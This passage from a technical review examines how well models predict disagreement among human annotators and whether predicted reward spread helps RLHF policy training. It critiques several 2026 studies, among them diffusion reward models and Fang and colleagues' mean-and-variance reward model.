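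| Dataset | Texts | Ratings per text | Scale | Best rank correlation | Correlation of yes/no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 35,800 | about 4 | 3-point | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Hate speech | 5,990 | about 11 | 3-point | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Toxic | 106,000 | mostly 5 | 5-point | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Squaring the correlations between predicted and observed variance suggests that the text accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation in observed variance. All the models pulled their predictions towards the middle. On an index of opposition that equals 1 when half the annotators choose each end of the scale, they predicted only about 0.4 for the most polarised texts.

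On the toxic-language data, the study's models scored 0.92 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, at detecting whether annotators disagreed at all. A program that predicted disagreement for every text would score the same, because annotators disagreed on about 85% of the texts.

The correlations are weak partly because a variance calculated from five ratings is a very noisy estimate. If ratings were normally distributed and the standard deviation of the true variances across texts were half their mean, even perfect predictions of the true variances would correlate at only about 0.53 with variances calculated from five ratings. With 11 ratings, the correlation would be about 0.71. Hate speech has the most ratings per text and the highest correlation, which fits this explanation. Better embeddings might also help, since the study used a small model that compresses each text into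 one vector.

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem for predicting the latent scale. The baseline used only whether each rating was above or below the middle and predicted the share above, yet it did almost as well as models that learned the whole distribution. This is possible because the variance of ratings depends on their location. In the five-category example used earlier, with the scale fixed at 1, a response with a location of 0 has a rating variance of 1.02, while one with a location of 2 has a variance of 0.40 because most of its ratings are 5s. A model that predicts only location can therefore predict some of the variance even if the latent scale never changes. To show that text also predicts the scale, researchers would have to beat a model with a predicted location and a constant scale.

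### From predicted spread to policy training

A reward model that detects disagreement among annotators is useful for review and for deciding where to collect more labels. Few studies have tested whether using such a model also leads to a better language model.

Two methods use spread directly in policy training, but they don't get it from a model of human judgements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and reduces rewards where its hand-crafted annotations vary most. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares the scores of two AI judges. If they differ by more than a set amount on a response, the method replaces that response's reward with the average for the other responses to the prompt. Because GRPO subtracts the group average from every reward, the policy then learns nothing from the disputed response.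 The method also uses each judge's uncertainty about its own score to weight that score.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing predicted spread. Their reward model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a reward is left, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this gives a sample of possible rewards, whose distribution can have any shape, including several peaks. The researchers compared these samples with repeated human ratings and found that the distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more. Policies trained on the model's rewards also improved.

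Neither finding shows that the spread improved the policy. The default reward is the mean of the samples, so policy training doesn't use the spread. Some of the peaks may come from how the researchers built the training targets. For preference-only data, they gave every chosen response the same fixed reward and every rejected response a reward 1 point lower. If the model can't predict whether a response won its comparison, the best distribution it can learn has a peak at each value, even if every annotator would have made the same choice. A version trained on ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, avoids this problem.

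Fang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their model outputs a mean and a variance. It trains on the share of annotators who preferred each response and on the AI-generated threshold labels described earlier. The loss term for the threshold labels is a location-scale ordered probit. The researchers report consistent gains over other reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, both in best-of-N selection and in policies trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard RLHF algorithm.

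The threshold labels make the results harder to interpret because they also contain information about how good each response is. A reward model with a constant spread could learn from them too. Only a comparison in which both models are trained on these labels would show what the predicted spread contributes.

Predicting spread can also have the unexpected effect of making a policy favour the majority's choice more strongly on pairs where opinions vary more, unless the developer also penalises spread. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. If both responses have a spread of 1, this share implies a gap between the means of 0.36. If both have a spread of 3, it implies a gap of 1.07, because more noise means that a larger gap is needed to produce the same share. With β = 0.5 and two responses that start equally likely, a policy trained on the means would choose A over B 67% of the time in the first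 case and 90% in the second.
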